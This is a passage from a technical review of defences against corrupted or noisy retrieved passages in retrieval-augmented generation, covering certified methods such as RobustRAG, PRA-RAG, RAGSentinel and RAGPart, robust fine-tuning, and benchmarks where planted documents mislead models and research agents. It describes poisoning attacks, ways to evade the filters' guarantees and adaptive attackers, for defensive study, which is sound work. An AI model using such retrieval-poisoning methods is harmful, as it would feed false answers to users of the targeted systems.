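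To compute the guarantee, the system widens the angle around the chosen vector until it takes in 50 of the 56 vectors. One corrupted passage can change at most 21 of them, so at least 29, more than half, stay within this angle, $R$. After the corruption, the system may choose a different subset, but its vector also has more than half of the vectors within an angle no larger than $R$. Two majorities of the same 56 vectors must share at least one member. The angle from the old choice to that shared vector is at most $R$, and so is the angle from there to the new choice. With $\mathcal{F}(X)$ for the choice from the clean passages and $\mathcal{F}(X')$ for the choice from the corrupted ones, this gives

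$$d\big(\mathcal{F}(X), \mathcal{F}(X')\big) \le 2R$$

The practical algorithm finds the smallest angle only approximately, which raises the limit to $3R$.

In the tests, this limit was loose. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it averaged about 70 degrees (1.23 radians) against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants passages written to rank highly and support a chosen wrong answer. For Vicuna-7B, the averages ranged from 99 to 134 degrees across attacks and datasets. Vectors 90 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the Vicuna-7B limits would allow a summary unrelated to the original.

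Even a tight limit would not determine the answer. Two articles that differ only in whether they name Steve Burton or Billy Miller may have similar embeddings but lead the model to different answers. The theorem also applies to the joined vector of the chosen subset, but the model receives a weighted average. For closed models such as GPT-5-mini, Llama-3-8B first converts that average back into text, and the proof does not cover this step.

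Tan and colleagues write that their certification does not need honest and corrupted text to be clearly separated. That is true of the limit on the angle, which relies only on counting. But they assume this separation in an appendix, because without it the chosen passages are not guaranteed to be honest.

They tested six models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5-mini, on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, a set of questions from users of the Bing search engine. With one corrupted passage out of eight, the attack success rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's answer, was between 0% and 9%. The table shows results for Mistral-7B under PoisonedRAG, with accuracy followed by the attack success rate:

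| Procedure | Natural Questions (%) | MS-MARCO (%) | HotpotQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 26 / 46 | 33 / 18 | 17 / 48 |
| RobustRAG, keyword | 66 / 9 | 66 / 12 | 56 / 24 |
| PRA-RAG, chosen passages as text | 47 / 9 | 59 / 4 | 41 / 11 |
| PRA-RAG, averaged embedding | 62 / 1 | 63 / 1 | 37 / 3 |

PRA-RAG stopped more attacks than RobustRAG but gave fewer correct answers, especially on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, however, it did better on both measures. In the third row, more attacks succeeded when the model was given the chosen text than when it was given the average, which suggests that the chosen subset sometimes still contained the corrupted passage. Averaging apparently weakens the attacker's message, but the theorem does not explain why.

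The number of subsets grows quickly with the number of passages, so the system examines a random sample of 200. The proof for this version shows only that the sampled angle is, with high probability, no larger than the true one. A safety guarantee would require it to be no smaller, because an angle that is too small understates the possible shift. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this without further assumptions, and they report that the two angles usually differed by less than 3%. In one of these tests, they corrupted four of 20 passages, which left 560 of the 1,140 three-passage subsets clean. That is just under half, so even the original theorem would not apply. Attacks still succeeded on at most 3% of questions.

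### RAGSentinel: a filter that relies on agreement

RAGSentinel removes suspicious passages and gives the model the rest as ordinary text. A separate encoder, BGE-M3 by default, processes the question alone and then the question with each passage. The system records how each passage changes the encoder's internal state, shortens unusually large changes, and then subtracts the average change from each one. The residual $z_i$ is meant to reflect a passage's specific claims rather than its general subject.

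The filter compares each residual with its nearest neighbours and with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the residuals. It keeps the passages that agree best with the others, up to half of the total.

The theorem has three main assumptions. Fewer than half of the $k$ passages are corrupted, the honest residuals lie close together, and every corrupted residual $z_j$ differs from every honest residual $z_i$ by at least a fixed amount:

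$$1 - \cos(z_j, z_i) \ge \gamma$$

If this gap is also large enough relative to the spread of the honest residuals, the model receives exactly $\lceil k/2 \rceil$ passages, all honest.

One condition is much stricter than it looks. It requires the average honest residual to be longer than $\frac{k}{k-2k'}\Delta_E$, where $k'$ is the number of corrupted passages and $\Delta_E$ is at least the largest distance between any two honest residuals. Because the system subtracts the average, the residuals sum to zero. With one corrupted passage out of ten, the average honest residual is therefore exactly one ninth as long as the corrupted one, so the corrupted residual must be more than $9 \times 1.25 = 11.25$ times as long as the largest distance between two honest ones. The nine honest search results would have to affect the encoder in almost the same way, which seems unlikely for pages from different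 websites.

The theorem therefore probably applies to few real searches. Developers also cannot check whether its conditions hold when the system is in use, because they would need to know which passages are corrupted.

The filter also helps outside the case the theorem describes. Quan and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, with one corrupted passage out of ten. Three attacks succeeded on 24% to 65% of questions against ordinary RAG and on 3% to 11% against RAGSentinel. Without an attack, the filter lowered Mistral's accuracy by at most 5 points, but it lowered Llama's from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO.

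A majority of uncorrupted passages alone was not enough to protect the system. When four of the ten passages were corrupted, attacks succeeded more often than the model answered correctly. The factor $\frac{k}{k-2k'}$ rises from 1.25 with one corrupted passage to 5 with four, so the uncorrupted passages would have to agree even more closely for the theorem to apply.

Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked, and these attackers succeeded only slightly more often. However, the attackers could not run the encoder to check their passages, and Quan and colleagues leave that stronger attack as an open problem. The encoder, BGE-M3, is publicly available, so an attacker who guessed which encoder the filter used could run it. RobustRAG's certificate holds even when the attacker knows the whole system.

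Removing every corrupted passage does not guarantee a correct answer either. With Mistral, RAGSentinel answered 69% of the Natural Questions sample correctly when there was no attack. The filter may also discard true updates. If Jason's role had just changed hands and only one article reported it, that article would be the outlier among uncorrupted but outdated ones.

### RAGPart: keeping a document out of the results

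RAGPart works inside the search system and defends against attackers who take a document that does not belong in the results and add words to make the retriever rank it highly. It cuts each document into $N$ fragments, embeds each fragment separately, and averages the embeddings within every group of $k$ fragments, which gives $\binom{N}{k}$ versions of each document. It then runs one search for each version and returns the documents that appear most often.

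Suppose the attacker's words occupy $n_p$ fragments of one document. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that an average containing one such fragment is harmless, and that only averages with two or more mislead the search. They also assume that, without an attack, every search returns the same documents. The corrupted document then stays out of the results if

$$\sum_{j=2}^{k} \binom{n_p}{j}\binom{N-n_p}{k-j} < \frac{1}{2}\binom{N}{k}$$

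The left side counts the averages that contain at least two corrupted fragments. If a document has five fragments, two of them corrupted, and each average covers three, then 3 of the 10 averages contain both corrupted fragments, so the condition holds. If one corrupted fragment were enough to mislead the search, 9 of the 10 averages would be harmful. Groups of three would then meet the condition only if each document had at least 11 fragments.

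The result therefore depends heavily on whether a single corrupted fragment is harmless. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume it is, because of how retrievers represent text. Contriever, one of the retrievers they tested, learned to give a random portion of a document almost the same embedding as the whole, so the uncorrupted fragments should keep the average embedding close to the document's real subject. An attacker could break this assumption with a fragment whose embedding is long enough to dominate the average, but Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that this would be hard to do and could be detected.

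An attacker can get around the theorem more simply by spreading the added words through the whole document, which corrupts every fragment, so the condition cannot hold. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this attack and report that RAGPart still reduced its success, so the defence can work where the theorem gives no protection.

The experiments tested four retrievers (Contriever, ANCE, multilingual E5 and GTE-large) on Natural Questions and FiQA, a set of financial questions. An attack counted as successful if the search returned at least one malicious document. No language model answered the questions, so the results do not measure how many wrong answers the defence would prevent.

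RAGPart cannot stop a false document that is relevant, because a retriever scores only how well a document matches the question, not whether it is true. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document claiming that the capital of France is Berlin. An article that names Billy Miller as the current Jason is a similar case.

### What certified training minimises

These methods all leave the trained model unchanged. For image and text classifiers, researchers have also developed certified training, which adjusts the weights to make a guarantee easier to prove.

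Let $S(x)$ be the set of all changes an attacker may make to an input $x$, and let $\mathcal{L}$ be the model's loss. Any attack that a developer finds gives a lower limit on the worst-case loss. A certificate needs an upper limit, $\overline{\mathcal{L}}(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x'_{\text{found}}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathcal{L}(x') \;\le\; \overline{\mathcal{L}}(x)$$

Adversarial training reduces the quantity on the left, and certified training reduces the upper limit on the right. The worst case can never exceed this limit, so reducing it far enough proves that no allowed change can cause a misclassification.

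One way to compute the limit is to pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose an attacker can set one pixel, $x_1$, anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 and another, $x_2$, between 0.1 and 0.3. If a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$, its output must lie between $2 \times 0.4 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.1$ and $2 \times 0.6 - 3 \times 0.1 = 0.9$. The next layer takes this interval as input, and the process repeats through the final layer.

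Suppose the final score for the correct class lies between 1.0 and 3.0, and the score for the only other class lies between −0.5 and 0.6. Even in the worst case, the correct class has the higher score, 1.0 to 0.6. Training calculates the loss from these two worst-case scores, which pushes the intervals further apart.

The same method works for a text classifier if the attacker may only replace words with listed synonyms. A ten-word sentence with five choices for each word has nearly 10 million versions. The developer does not have to test them all, because an interval at each position can cover the vectors of all five choices. The method usually reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs.

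### Why these limits are hard to compute for retrieved text

Noise-augmented and adversarial fine-tuning train on a sample of possible passages. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible passages of exactly 100 tokens, so a low loss on the sample puts no upper limit on the loss for the rest.

A developer could try to calculate such a limit with intervals, but the intervals would start out very wide. The author of a passage can use any token, not just the few related words that a synonym list allows at each position, so the interval for each coordinate would have to cover the whole vocabulary.

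The structure of a language model makes this worse. Its attention layers determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the attacker's text could receive anywhere from none to nearly all of the attention, the calculation would have to allow for the uncorrupted passages having almost no influence. Interval calculations also don't account for how numbers depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but subtracting the two intervals gives a range from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate over dozens of layers and again with every token of the answer.

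The main obstacle is that a model able to learn a new fact from one passage can also be misled by one, and even an exact calculation would not change this. If a model learns from a single passage that Steve Burton plays Jason, it would probably also accept the same passage with Billy Miller's name in it. To be certified against one arbitrary passage, the model would have to rely on agreement among several passages or on its memory. RobustRAG makes the passages vote, so its proof does not depend on what happens inside the model.

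### Guarantees belong to the procedure

Nobody appears to have trained a RAG generator or retriever against a certificate, although the evidence is indirect. The survey by Tran and colleagues covers many training methods but describes none of them as minimising a proven upper limit on the loss. Some train retrievers on misleading passages or on text with typing errors. Others train generators on bad passages, as RetRobust, RAAT and RbFT do, or teach them when to trust a passage over their memory. The survey could have missed a method described mainly as certified training, because Tran and colleagues searched for terms such as "defense" and "robustness" and followed citations from several papers on attacks.

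The existing guarantees therefore apply to the answer procedure, the filter or the search method, not to the trained weights. RobustRAG's certificates still depend on the model, because the model's answers are the votes. A developer who fine-tunes the model has to compute the certificates again, and some questions may no longer have one.

### How training could widen the voting margin

Training could still raise certified accuracy by improving the individual votes. With one corrupted passage out of ten, RobustRAG certifies the winner if it leads by more than one vote among the nine honest passages. Suppose four of these are current articles about Burton's role, two are outdated articles that name Miller, and three are useless. In this invented example, training teaches the model to find the answer whenever a passage contains it and to reply "I don't know" otherwise:

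| Honest passages | Votes before training | Votes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Four current articles | Burton 3, no answer 1 | Burton 4 |
| Two outdated articles | Miller 2 | Miller 2 |
| Three useless passages | Miller 1, Gerhardt 1, no answer 1 | No answer 3 |
| Total | Burton 3, Miller 3, Gerhardt 1 | Burton 4, Miller 2 |

Before training, Burton and Miller are tied, so there is no certificate. After training, Burton leads by two, and no text in the planted passage can change the result. The outdated articles still produce two wrong votes, because nothing in either article shows that it is out of date.

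This is an inference from the voting rule, not an experimental result. Xiang and colleagues state that RobustRAG is compatible with fine-tuning. To save computation, they suggest fine-tuning the model so that it no longer needs worked examples in the prompt. Their main experiments use existing models without further training.

The training target would affect the vote. RetRobust and RbFT train a model to give the correct answer from memory when a passage is useless. The three useless passages would then add three correct votes if the memorized answer is Burton, but three wrong ones if it is Miller, in which case Miller would win by 5 to 4. The same outdated fact can produce all the votes from memory, so they are not independent evidence. Training the model to abstain avoids this problem, and the *DisentQA* results suggest that such training is feasible.

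Abstaining can cause problems for RobustRAG's keyword method, however. With the default settings, a certificate against one corrupted passage requires the model to give an answer for each of at least five honest passages. A model that learned to abstain more often could answer for fewer than five, even if all its remaining answers were correct. The developer would then have to raise the threshold for keeping a keyword.

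For multiple-choice questions, it should even be possible to train against the certificate directly. Let $p_i(b)$ be the probability that the model gives to option $b$ after reading honest passage $i$, and let $a$ be the correct option. Suppose the system adds up these probabilities instead of counting whole votes. Each planted passage can then reduce the lead of the correct option by at most 1, so training could minimise

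$$\max\left(0,\; k' - \sum_i p_i(a) + \max_{b \ne a} \sum_i p_i(b)\right)$$

Once the correct option leads by more than $k'$, the loss is zero and the answer is certified. The formula contains only the honest passages, so the developer would not need to search for attacks or calculate intervals through the network. The guarantee would cover only the questions on which the developer had checked the lead, and it would no longer hold if someone put all ten passages back into one prompt.

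## Whether the gains persist in stronger models

Most of the training results so far come from models released in 2023 and 2024, especially Llama-2. Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* that elaborate methods matter less as models become more capable, because newer models do about as well with simple fine-tuning. The paper first appeared as *Revisiting Robust RAG*, the source of the variance-penalty experiments described earlier. If the argument holds, a developer with a recent model can skip adversarial training and train on ordinary search results.

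### Simple and complex training on four models

The simple strategies differ only in which passage accompanies each training question: the top search result, a golden passage containing the answer, a random passage from the question's search results, or an irrelevant passage. RetRobust mixes several kinds of passage, while RAAT and the variance penalty also change the loss. A "random" passage in these experiments is often useful, unlike the unrelated paragraph about the Pyramids.

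Ding and colleagues trained on about 79,000 to 90,000 questions each from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and on 2,474 from WebQuestions. At test time, they put the top five search results in the prompt. The table gives EM averaged over the four datasets:

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| Golden passage | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
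| Random search result | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Variance penalty | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

The variance penalty beat training on a random search result by 5.6 points with Llama-2 but trailed it by 1.4 with Llama-3. RAAT scored 44.3 with Llama-3, lower than both of the simple strategies in the table. The results for the two Llama models therefore fit the argument well.

The Qwen models fit the apparent trend less well. The variance penalty trailed by 1.7 points with Qwen1.5, the older of the two, so it has an advantage with only one of the four models. About half of that advantage comes from the small WebQuestions test set, where each score has a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points. Much of the trend may therefore reflect something particular to Llama-2.

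These tests also measure accuracy with ordinary search results, not how much accuracy drops when noise is added. A method could reduce that drop and still show no advantage here if the top five results seldom contained misleading passages.

### Recomputing the spread between strategies

Ding and colleagues summarise the effect of training strategy as the relative spread between the best and worst scores:

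$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best} - \text{worst}}{\text{worst}}$$

Ding and colleagues report that this spread fell from 59.60% with Llama-2 to 16.94% with Llama-3 on WebQuestions. Higher scores alone account for part of any such fall, because a gap of 4 points is 20% of a score of 20 but only 10% of a score of 40. Some of the Llama-2 spreads in the paper's first version also do not match the scores they summarise.

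The next table therefore starts from the individual EM scores on HotpotQA. One weak fine-tuned baseline, labelled RALM, has a large effect on the result, so the table gives the spread with and without it:

| Model | Worst → best, with RALM | Spread | Worst → best, without RALM | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.21 → 34.38 | 31.2% | 30.67 → 34.38 | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.64 → 36.72 | 32.9% | 35.19 → 36.72 | 4.3% |
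| Qwen1.5-7B | 24.44 → 29.68 | 21.4% | 26.95 → 29.68 | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.37 → 30.47 | 15.5% | 29.58 → 30.47 | 3.0% |

The spread does not shrink between the two Llama generations when the baseline is included. When the baseline is excluded, the spread falls by about two thirds in both families, which supports the argument better than the published statistic does. The best strategy also changes, from the variance penalty for Llama-2 to training on the top search result for Llama-3.

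The pattern varies across datasets. Between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, the spread fell from 9.0% to 2.0% on TriviaQA but rose from 9.0% to 11.2% on WebQuestions. The WebQuestions test set is small, which makes both this rise and the large fall for the Llama models on the same dataset hard to interpret.

In another experiment, the researchers gave each training question three passages and varied how many were golden. Replacing three golden passages with three random search results raised average EM by 1.75 points for Llama-2 and 1.50 points for Llama-3. The choice of passages thus mattered about as much for the newer model, although random search results were also easier to choose than golden passages.

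### Larger models in the same family

Llama-3-8B is only slightly larger than Llama-2-7B, so comparing them says little about size. Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, using RetRobust, the top result, a golden passage or a random search result. The table shows the gap in EM points between the best and worst of these four strategies:

| Model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
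|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.42 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-70B | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.87 | 2.34 |

In the Qwen family, the gap between the four strategies for choosing training passages narrows up to 3 billion weights but no further. On HotpotQA, the gap is larger for Llama-2-70B than for Llama-2-7B, where it is 1.09 points. Beyond a few billion weights, the choice of training passages therefore does not seem to matter less as models grow. However, most of these gaps are small enough that chance could explain much of the difference between them.

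The two 70B models allow a clearer comparison of generations. With Llama-2-70B, RetRobust beat training on top results by 0.8 points on HotpotQA and 1.1 on Natural Questions. With Llama-3-70B, it led by 0.2 points on HotpotQA and trailed by 0.2 on Natural Questions. The benefit of the mixture was small in the older model and disappeared in the newer one.

These larger-model tests include neither RAAT nor the variance penalty. They show that simple ways of choosing passages give similar results in large models, but they do not test whether adversarial training would still help these models. All the models are dense, meaning they use every weight for each token. Ding and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

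Larger or newer models did not always give better answers in this set-up, either. Mistral-7B reached 44.4 EM on Natural Questions, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 40.0. All models used the same learning rate, which may have suited some better than others, so these scores may not reflect what each model could achieve.

### What simple fine-tuning adds

Even if complex training has lost its advantage, fine-tuning still made a large difference. Training on random search results raised Llama-3-8B's average from 34.8 to 48.3. Some of this gain may not reflect better use of retrieved text, because exact match also rewards a model for learning the length and wording of the reference answers.

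For example, the untrained Llama-2 scored 0 EM but 13.1 F1 on WebQuestions, so its answers shared words with the references but never matched one exactly. Its prompt asked for short phrases and gave three examples.

A comparison across datasets helps to separate the two effects. The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA alone and tested it on the other three datasets. All the trained models in this table received one random search result per question:

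| Test dataset | Untrained | Trained on HotpotQA | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 30.0 | 34.1 | 43.4 |
| WebQuestions | 27.0 | 28.7 | 53.2 |
| TriviaQA | 58.8 | 61.9 | 60.6 |

Training on the same dataset used for testing added 13.8 points on average, while training on HotpotQA added only 3.0. A general ability to use search results should carry over from one set of factual questions to another, so the difference probably comes mostly from learning the phrasing and types of answers in each dataset. On TriviaQA, however, training on HotpotQA helped slightly more than training on TriviaQA itself.

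Kim and Park's results are consistent with this. They accepted any answer containing the reference answer, and the RetRobust recipe barely changed Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score. Ding and colleagues used strict exact match, and the recipe raised the same model's HotpotQA score from 23.3 to 36.1. The training data and test sets differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a more lenient metric would remove much of the reward for matching the expected format.

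The distinction matters to developers deciding what to train. If a product needs short answers in a fixed form, a gain from learning that form is useful, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the model has learned to ignore the Gerhardt passage.

### Confidence, transfer and attention

Ding and colleagues give three reasons why a stronger model might need less elaborate training. The first is that it is better at judging its own answers. They define confidence as the average probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, and compare correct with incorrect answers. The table gives the difference on HotpotQA, in percentage points:

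| Model | Untrained | Random search result | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | −2.0 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.3 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0 | 15.6 | 15.8 |

Without training, Llama-2 was more confident when it was wrong, while Llama-3 was more confident when it was right. But only about 240 of the untrained Llama-2's answers (3.3%) counted as correct. Many of the others may have been right but too long for exact match, which would make the comparison of little use. The Qwen models, whose untrained scores are much closer together, show no improvement from the older generation to the newer one.

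Ding and colleagues describe the difference as calibration, but that term normally means that confidence matches accuracy, so a model that is 90% confident should be right 90% of the time. The untrained Llama-3 averaged more than 91% confidence on both right and wrong answers but scored 23.3 EM. Training also more than doubled the gap between Llama-3's confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, so this measure does not show that a newer model has nothing left to learn.

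The second reason is that simple training carries over well to other datasets. After training on HotpotQA, Llama-2 scored 3.4 points higher on that dataset with the variance penalty than with random search results. On the other three datasets, the two strategies were level, with averages of 40.6 and 40.7. With Llama-3, the variance penalty averaged 42.3 and random search results averaged 41.6.

This is a good reason to prefer simple training, but model strength does not explain it, because the complex method had already lost its advantage on new datasets with the weaker model. That method may have fitted Llama-2 more closely to HotpotQA's questions without making it more resistant to bad passages in general.

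As evidence for the third reason, the researchers plotted how much attention each layer gave to the five passages for one question. The trained models concentrated on the passage containing the answer in layers 9 to 16, regardless of training strategy. The untrained model did not, and it answered incorrectly. A single question illustrates the difference in attention but doesn't establish how common it is. The plot also suggests that simple training is enough to produce the useful pattern, which is a weaker claim than that newer models need no training.

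### One false passage against a current model

The strategies for selecting passages did not include contradictory passages, although RAAT adds altered passages of its own. The later version of the paper tests the strategies on RAGuard, a set of political claims with supporting, misleading and irrelevant evidence. Ding and colleagues report that the gap between the best and worst strategies on this set was 21.45% for Llama-2-7B and 1.92% for Llama-3-8B.

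A small gap means that the strategies performed similarly, but all of them may have performed badly. The gap would be zero, for example, if misleading evidence deceived the model equally often after every kind of training. Developers need to know how far accuracy falls when a false passage appears, and experiments from 2026 measure this directly.

*RAGStress* tested five models under 15 conditions on 700 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Without retrieval, the models' scores differed by up to 44 points. With a clean knowledge base, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, so the models would have looked almost equal in an ordinary RAG evaluation.

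The models' scores diverged again when the knowledge base was corrupted. DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model, scored 77.1% without retrieval, 99.9% with clean passages and 50.4% with passages containing false facts. Its score was therefore 26.7 points lower with false passages than with none. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much, despite scoring much higher without retrieval. Stronger factual memory did not reliably protect a model from false text, though *RAGStress* tested only five models and rightly calls the result illustrative.

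Off-topic passages did far less damage, lowering each of the five models' scores by at most 5 points. This supports the view that modern models handle irrelevant text fairly well. After a 5-point drop, DeepSeek R1 would still score about 95%, far above its 77.1% without retrieval, so its prompts must still have contained some useful text. The result shows that the model could ignore distractions when it also had good evidence, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would perform when a search returns nothing useful.

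The problem is more severe for deep research agents, systems in which a model runs a series of searches before it answers. *DRNOISE* (2026) added a single misleading document to the material available to such agents. Among the four models that performed well on clean material, accuracy fell by 66.0 to 87.7 points:

| Model | Accuracy with the misleading document | Formerly correct tasks on which the model adopted the false value |
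|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 1.0% | 96.3% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash, the fourth model, also fell to 1.0%. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 had scored 81.7% and 82.0% without the misleading document, so clean accuracy did not predict the difference between them when it was present. Qwen3-32B lost fewer points only because it had answered just 13.0% of the clean tasks correctly.

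In a check of 100 tasks, GPT-5.4 retrieved both the true and the false information every time and still usually chose the false, so poor searching does not fully explain its errors. It retrieved what *DRNOISE* calls the complete route, apparently the full chain of evidence for the right answer, in only 16 of them. An agent that found one article naming Burton and another naming Miller would need to look for further evidence, such as a dated cast announcement. GPT-5.4 averaged only 4.5 searches per task.

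Accuracy also depended on the program that runs the searches. With ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and searching, the misleading document reduced accuracy from 81.7% to 15.7%. With MiroFlow, another agent program, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 22.0%. MiroFlow was less accurate on clean material but lost 18 fewer points. Training and filtering produce similar trade-offs.

Tests with planted documents probably overstate how often ordinary searches go wrong. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that artificial passages differ from those retrieved from Wikipedia and established news outlets, and uses realistic retrieval instead. The fall in *DRNOISE* is better read as measuring how much harm one well-placed document can do, which is what matters for open web search.

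### Reasoning models and irrelevant text

Evidence from 2026 gives little support to the idea that models trained to reason at length before answering will notice when a passage is irrelevant. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that even random documents, not designed to mislead, can sharply reduce the accuracy of strong reasoning models. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) reports that on-topic noise made reasoning errors worse even when the search had retrieved some of the concepts the model needed.

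These findings seem to conflict with the small effect of off-topic passages in *RAGStress*, but the different tasks may explain much of the gap. A model choosing among four options needs only enough evidence to recognise one of them, whereas a model working through several steps can pick up an irrelevant fact at any step and build on it. Yoran and colleagues saw this in Llama-2, where random passages sometimes disrupted the intermediate questions.

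*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) compared models with and without extended reasoning on tasks that require outside tools. The reasoning models had lower robustness scores in most scenarios, with a delivery service among the exceptions. In their written reasoning, these models often invented information that made the noise seem to fit instead of discarding it, which may explain the lower scores. Given the Gerhardt passage, such a model might conclude that Gerhardt had taken over the role of Jason, a claim that appears nowhere in the text.

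*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on logic puzzles with irrelevant rules or contradictory premises. Most models could follow chains of up to 128 simple deductions almost perfectly. Reasoning models detected contradictory premises more often than the other models, but still far from reliably, and their success depended on where the contradiction appeared. They had no consistent advantage with irrelevant rules.

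These results may not transfer to retrieval, because logic puzzles lack the dates and sources that help a reader choose between two news articles. But the results show that a model can reason correctly from each statement to the next without checking whether the statements are compatible. Longer reasoning then gives a false passage more chances to affect the answer.

Other results are more favourable. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) mixed random documents into the top five search results until they made up about 70% of the set, and its system's F1 scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA fell only slightly. The system labels irrelevant documents as negative evidence and uses them to guide further searches. The paper tested its own method and used random documents, which are usually the easiest to dismiss, but the result suggests that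 a better answering procedure can partly make up for a model's weak resistance to irrelevant documents.

Training can still help reasoning models. *Lost in the Noise* proposes RARE, a reinforcement-learning reward for identifying helpful information among noise, and reports that it improves accuracy with both clean and noisy inputs. Similarly, adding passage labelling to RbFT's training improved the use of good passages. The RARE result also limits what can be concluded from Ding and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning strategies, because none of those strategies rewarded a model for identifying which evidence was useful.

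The evidence on how these gains change with model size is mixed. *ARMOR*'s lead over the best competing method shrank sharply as model size increased in the Qwen family, but fell only from 11.7 points to 10.4 between Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. All of these models are small, so neither trend is enough to predict the lead in a model many times larger.

### New noise, new search systems and further training

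Training a model to resist one kind of noise is useful only if the resistance carries over to whatever a deployed system retrieves. In the earlier tests, RAAT and ATM showed some transfer to false passages from unfamiliar models, but with large losses in accuracy. Both methods were also trained and tested on noise that changes meaning, such as a false name or an off-topic paragraph.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, argue that earlier work on RAG robustness overlooked changes that leave the meaning intact, which they call implicit noise. For example, two pages can report the same cast announcement in different formats, one as a paragraph and the other as a table, and a robust model should answer the same way from either. Training passages cut from a single copy of Wikipedia give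 a model little practice at this.

The mix of noise also depends on the search system. *Magic Mushroom* (2025) compared retrievers that match words, compare embeddings, or do both, and found that the mix varied substantially across subject areas. It suggests that this variation explains why earlier studies recommended conflicting RAG settings. A model trained on one retriever's mistakes may therefore face different ones when a developer switches retrievers. When Yoran and colleagues switched from Google to ColBERTv2, RetRobust's training mixture lost almost all its advantage over training on top results.

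A less drastic change is to add a reranker, a model that reorders the search results. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, a revised version of the *Neuro-RIT* paper, tested several fine-tuned models with and without one. The table shows average accuracy over seven datasets:

| Model | Ordinary search results | Reranked results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no further training | 60.1 | 59.7 |
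| RetRobust (Llama-2-13B) | 56.1 | 57.1 |
| InstructRAG | 60.1 | 63.2 |
| PA-RAG | 64.2 | 68.0 |
| NeuRIT | 66.3 | 69.5 |

InstructRAG trains a model to explain how the answer follows from noisy documents. It did no better than the untrained Llama-3 with ordinary search results but led by 3.5 points with reranked ones. PA-RAG's lead grew from 4.1 points to 8.3, and NeuRIT's from 6.2 to 9.8. Training therefore helped more with reranking, perhaps because the trained models had learned to make better use of well-ordered evidence. But reranking improves the search results, so the test does not show what would happen with a worse retriever.

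The table also shows how quickly newer models can overtake one trained for robustness. The released RetRobust model, though larger, scored 4 points below a newer model that had received no noise training. It was ahead on only two of the seven datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ. Developers who replace their base model have to repeat the robustness training or do without it, because the trained weights do not fit the new model.

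A robust model may also be fine-tuned later for another purpose, such as a new writing style or a specialised subject. The closest evidence on whether its robustness would last comes from robustness training itself. Training *ARMOR*'s sub-tasks in a fixed sequence apparently made the model forget earlier skills, and ATM's accuracy on PopQA fell between its first two adversarial rounds. Neither experiment tested later training on an unrelated task, where the examples would contain no bad passages to reinforce what the model had learned. A developer who fine-tunes a robust model again would have to rerun the noise tests to check whether it is still robust.

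## What the data, training and guarantees cost

The cost of making a model robust comes from making and checking the examples, training on them, and doing any extra work on each user question. The first two costs occur once per model, while the third grows with the number of questions.

Published figures cover only some of these costs. Yoran and colleagues report a training time but do not name the GPU. The training details in *ARMOR* list four A100 GPUs and the number of rounds but no hours, and the main text of Lee and colleagues' paper names one H200 GPU but gives no training time. Where no paper supplies a figure, the times below are estimates that assume a GPU performs $10^{14}$ operations per second, about a third of an A100's advertised maximum. The prices assume 2 dollars per GPU hour and 30 dollars per hour of human work.

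### Operations per training token

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. When a model reads a token, each weight takes part in about one of each, so this forward pass costs 2 operations per weight. The backward pass, which works out how to change the weights, costs about 4. Half of that carries the error signal back through the layers, and half computes the change to each weight. For $N$ weights and $D$ training tokens, counting repeats, the total is

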